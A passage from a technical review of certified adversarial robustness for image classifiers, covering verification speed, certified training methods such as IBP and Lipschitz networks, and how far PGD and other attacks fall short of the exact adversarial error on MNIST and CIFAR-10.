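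The speed is also specific to the ε used in training. When Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for the small LP-trained MNIST network, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply just above 0.102, almost exactly the largest ε for which the network was trained to be robust. The SDP-trained network and the adversarially trained fully connected one had no such threshold.

A network with few unstable ReLUs can still distinguish one digit from another, because a ReLU may be on for every allowed change to one image and off for every allowed change to another. However, the networks trained for larger ε have fewer ReLUs that switch between images in this way. At ε = 0.1, about 1,550 of the small network's 4,804 ReLUs were provably always on for an average image, and at ε = 0.4 about 4,350 were. The network trained for ε = 0.4 is therefore close to linear around each image. This makes it easy to verify, at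 about 5 seconds per image, and may help explain why it misclassifies 26% of unaltered digits.

### Training for stable ReLUs

If unstable ReLUs slow verification, training can discourage them directly. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each ReLU, using the lower bound l and upper bound u on its input:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

For a stable ReLU, the product of the bounds l and u is positive, and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. A ReLU with bounds of 1 and 3, for example, has a penalty of −0.999. A ReLU with bounds of −1 and 2 is unstable and has a penalty of 0.76. Because the penalty is a smooth function, training can reduce it gradually by moving the bounds to the same side of zero. The bounds are computed with a form of interval arithmetic that never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable.

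Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty. All the networks used adversarial training, l1 regularisation and pruning, and MIPVerify was limited to two minutes per image. On MNIST, the penalty made the main search 4 to 13 times faster and reduced test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The share of images certified rose from 91.58% to 94.33% at ε = 0.1, and from 77.99% to 80.68% at ε = 0.3. A heavier penalty at ε = 0.1 cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made the search 65 times faster, but reduced test accuracy by one percentage point.

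The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. At ε = 8/255, the certified share almost tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and the share of images that withstood PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The second network was probably less robust than the first, but MIPVerify could prove much more of its robustness within the time limit. At ε = 2/255, where MIPVerify could already certify most of the images that withstood PGD, the certified share rose only from 45.53% to 45.93%.

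### Certified accuracy since then

The residual network's adversarial error at ε = 8/255 is at most 77.60%, so its certified accuracy is only 22.4%. The verifier left 31 images undecided, and the network classifies only 27% of unaltered images correctly. No verifier could therefore have certified many more images, and any large improvement had to come from training.

Most certified training of ReLU networks now uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which minimises a worst-case loss computed with interval arithmetic. These bounds are looser than those from the LP dual, but training with them produces better networks, apparently because tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine IBP with adversarial examples. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also trained each network to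 imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". Their verifier certified most of the MNIST test set for the student networks, but none of the first ten images for any teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each.

IBP alone can do almost as well at larger ε. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several older methods and certified 35.35% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 with plain IBP, within half a percentage point of Melis and colleagues' result. They concluded that progress at larger ε has stalled.

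The highest figures at 8/255 come from a different type of network, designed so that no output score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as having a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing pixels by at most ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise any other by at most ε, so an image is certain to keep its label if the top score leads by more than 2ε, or about 0.063 at ε = 8/255. Checking this requires only one run of the network and no search. SortNet, a network of this type, reached 40.39%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) raised this to 41.78% by adding ten million AI-generated images to the training data.

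| Dataset | ε | Best certified accuracy, Tjeng and colleagues | Later certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.26% | 98.53% (Melis and colleagues) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 75.81% | 94.00% (Kaulen and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.80% | 65.08% (Melis and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 22.40% | 35.84% with ReLUs (Melis and colleagues); 41.78% with SortNet (Altstidl and colleagues) |

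Some of the later figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by checking results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings using separate images instead, every method they tried on CIFAR-10 did worse.

The largest gain is on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the share of images without a certificate fell from about 24% to 6%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, more than half of the images lack a certificate even with the best network. De Palma found that imitating a teacher improved certified accuracy only slightly at this ε, and suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there.

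## How close PGD attacks came to the true adversarial error

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the error it finds is only a lower bound on a network's true adversarial error. Measuring the gap requires the exact error, which researchers could not compute for image classifiers until complete verifiers could handle small networks.

### Earlier comparisons of minimum distortions

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check an attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW). They took ten MNIST images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. The CW attack searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

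d(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

Here d is the distance from the original image x, and c is a weight. The penalty g is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target label's score, or zero once the target label's score is the highest. Starting from the attack's result, Reluplex then searched for closer adversarial examples until it had determined the minimum distortion to within 0.001.

Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on a normally trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained version. On both networks, the attack's l∞ distances were within about 12% of the true minimum on average. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found it. Moving the image in random directions first helped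 little. Where the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others.

The 38 cases that Reluplex finished on the normally trained network are probably not typical. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 in those cases and 0.063 across all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was nearby.

Carlini and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, in the 35 cases that finished on both networks. These are true minimums, so a weak attack can't explain the gain. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the minimum fell, by 13% on average.

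The two tiny networks that Weng and colleagues tested show how an attack can distort a comparison. For random targets, the CW attack found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.0806 on the smaller network and 0.0811 on the deeper one, so the two look equally robust. The exact mean distances are 0.0777 and 0.0682, which show that the deeper network is less robust. The attack overestimated the distance by 4% on the smaller network and 19% on the deeper one.

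Errors in an attack's distance estimates affect the measured adversarial error only for images whose true minimum distortion is close to ε. At ε = 0.1, an attack that overestimates every distance by 12% would miss only the images whose true minimum distortion is between about 0.089 and 0.1. The gap between the attack's estimate and the true adversarial error therefore depends on how many images fall in that range.

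### PGD compared with the exact error

Tjeng and colleagues ran this comparison on full test sets. The table lists the adversarial error found by PGD and the true error, or the range that contains it. The last column is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies the original correctly but an adversarial example exists within ε.

| Network | Training | ε | Error found by PGD | True adversarial error | Vulnerable images missed |
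|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP dual | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP dual | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | LP dual | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | LP dual | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
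| MNIST, large convolutional | LP dual | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, fully connected | SDP dual | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | LP dual | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | LP dual | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without any change, because these count as errors even if the attack finds nothing. On the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1, PGD's 411 errors include 189 such images, so it found adversarial examples for 222 of the 249 vulnerable images and missed 27, or 11%. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285.

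At ε = 0.1, PGD's estimate of this network's adversarial error was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value, which is close enough for most purposes. At ε = 0.4, the estimate was almost ten points too low, which put the network's adversarial accuracy at 61% when it was 51%.

PGD can also overstate the difference in adversarial error between two networks. At ε = 0.3, the error found by PGD was three percentage points lower for the large convolutional network than for the small one, but the true difference is only about 1.6 points. PGD overstated it because it missed 34% of the vulnerable images on the large network and 21% on the small one.

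On CIFAR-10, PGD underestimated the adversarial error by at most two percentage points, but it missed between 15% and 23% of the vulnerable images. Values of ε are not comparable across the two datasets, so the small ε used for CIFAR-10 does not make PGD more reliable there than on MNIST.

How close PGD came to the true adversarial error is mostly unknown for two of the MNIST networks. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, PGD may have missed anywhere from almost none to half of the vulnerable images, depending on how many of the 300 images that MIPVerify left undecided are vulnerable. On the SDP-trained network, PGD missed at least 28% of the vulnerable images. The pruned version of that network has almost the same test error and an adversarial error between 15.03% and 18.26%. If pruning left robustness roughly unchanged, PGD missed between a third and a half of the vulnerable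 images on the original.

### How far to trust the comparison

A stronger version of PGD would have missed fewer images. Tjeng and colleagues report that PGD took 8 steps per image in adversarial training for one network and 200 for the other. Their main results use a single configuration of PGD as the attack, but they do not appear to give its number of steps or random starts, so it is unclear how many more adversarial examples a more thorough search would have found.

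The network tested at ε = 0.1 came from Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which reported the same PGD error, 4.11%, so Tjeng and colleagues may have reused that figure. The two papers' test errors for the network differ by nine images (1.80% and 1.89%), so the count of 27 missed images could be slightly off. The gaps at higher ε are too large for such a discrepancy to matter.

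Wong and Kolter also tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. On the robust network, it found an error of 3.93%, not far below PGD's, so one step was almost enough, at least at this small ε. On a normally trained network of the same design, FGSM found an error of 50% and PGD found 82%.

MIPVerify's advantage over PGD depends on its solver. With Gurobi, it found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some others. With the open-source solver GLPK, it ran out of time on some images and found errors on only 3.50% of all images at ε = 0.1, fewer than PGD did.

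### Why PGD misses some adversarial examples

Tjeng and colleagues attribute PGD's misses to where it starts. Following the gradient leads to an adversarial example from only some starting points within the allowed range. These points form the adversarial examples' basin of attraction. With one random start, the chance of success equals the basin's share of the allowed range.

When an image's minimum distortion is just below ε, adversarial examples can exist only near the edge of the range, so the basin is probably small. The basin should be large when the minimum is far below ε, because adversarial examples are then likely to fill a good part of the range.

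To test this, Tjeng and colleagues used the four small LP-trained MNIST networks, for which they could compute the minimum distortion of each vulnerable image. They grouped the images by minimum distortion in bins 0.01 wide and ran PGD on each image from one random start. On all four networks, PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε.

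"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" points out that a developer could use this to make a network that only looks robust, by training it so that as many images as possible have a minimum adversarial distortion just below ε. PGD would then fail on many of these images, though all of them would be vulnerable.

Distance from the limit only partly explains why PGD missed images. For images with the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger ε. Distance alone would predict more success on those networks, because a larger ε leaves more room beyond the nearest adversarial example, which should make the basin larger. Training for a larger ε may change the loss so that its gradient is less useful for finding adversarial examples, but the experiment did not test this. Each ε in the comparison has its own network, so the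 rise in missed images from 11% to 43% could come from the training as well as from ε itself.

The basin account also indicates when more random starts would help. If the basin fills a share p of the allowed range, the chance that at least one of n independent starts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random start has a probability p = 5% of succeeding, 20 starts find an adversarial example 64% of the time and 100 starts more than 99% of the time. With p = 0.01%, 100 starts succeed only 1% of the time. Repeating PGD would therefore recover many moderately hard cases but few of the hardest. This fits what Carlini and colleagues saw with the CW attack, where random steps helped little but a step in the right direction was enough.

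### Whether stronger attacks close the gap

A different kind of attack may help where more starts are not enough. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) developed an attack for ReLU networks that does not use gradient descent. Adversarial accuracy under this attack was similar to that under PGD and CW on some networks. On others it was significantly lower, so PGD and CW had overestimated the robustness of those networks.

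AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. The combination helps because attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images.

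The most extensive comparison here of combined attacks with exact values is in Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They trained 18 small networks, nine for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, and used about 2,250 test images from each dataset. For each image, they ran seven attacks, kept the nearest adversarial example, and used MIPVerify to find the true minimum distortion. PGD works at a fixed ε, so they repeated it at different values of ε to find the smallest at which it succeeded. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

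| Attack | Mean overestimate of distance, MNIST | Mean overestimate of distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| CW | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| All seven combined | 4.1% | 2.2% |

Combining the attacks removed more than half of PGD's overestimate on MNIST and almost 90% of it on CIFAR-10. Variety mattered more than the strength of any one attack. On MNIST, the Brendel & Bethge attack alone overestimated distances by 18.5%, more than PGD did, but dropping it from the set raised the combined overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%, while dropping PGD raised it only to 4.3%. Extra computation made little difference. With faster settings, the seven attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and gave overestimates of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

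The overestimates were also consistent. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained about 99% of the variation in the true minimum distances, so Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting an attack's distance to estimate the true minimum. The estimate can be wrong for any particular image, so it is not a certificate.

Adversarial training made the combined attacks less accurate for all six network designs. On average, their overestimate of adversarial accuracy rose from 3.1% to 5.2% on MNIST and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10. These errors are small, but they exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training.

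Marro and Lombardi's results probably somewhat overstate how well attacks perform. They excluded the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which MIPVerify could not establish the exact minimum, and attacks may do worse on those. The networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and adversarial training used ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Tjeng and colleagues' largest gap was at ε = 0.4, where the combined attacks might do much worse.

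AutoAttack did less well in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), which used it to find the smallest successful ε for 40 images on each of three MNIST networks. A complete verifier then tried to lower that value in steps of 2%, with a limit of 30 minutes. It succeeded in 53% of the 120 cases, with an average reduction of 26% and a maximum of 58%. The true gaps may be larger, because the verifier considered only the wrong label that AutoAttack had last reached and could run out of time.

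The two studies used different networks and attacks, so the difference between their results has no single clear cause. It may be partly because AutoAttack's PGD components look for any adversarial example within a given ε, not the nearest one. This distinction would matter less for measuring adversarial error, where any adversarial example within ε is enough.

Larger adversarially trained networks often have too few exact values to check the attacks against. On De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks, for example, the verifier certified almost no images, so the true adversarial accuracy could be close to AutoAttack's figure or far below it.
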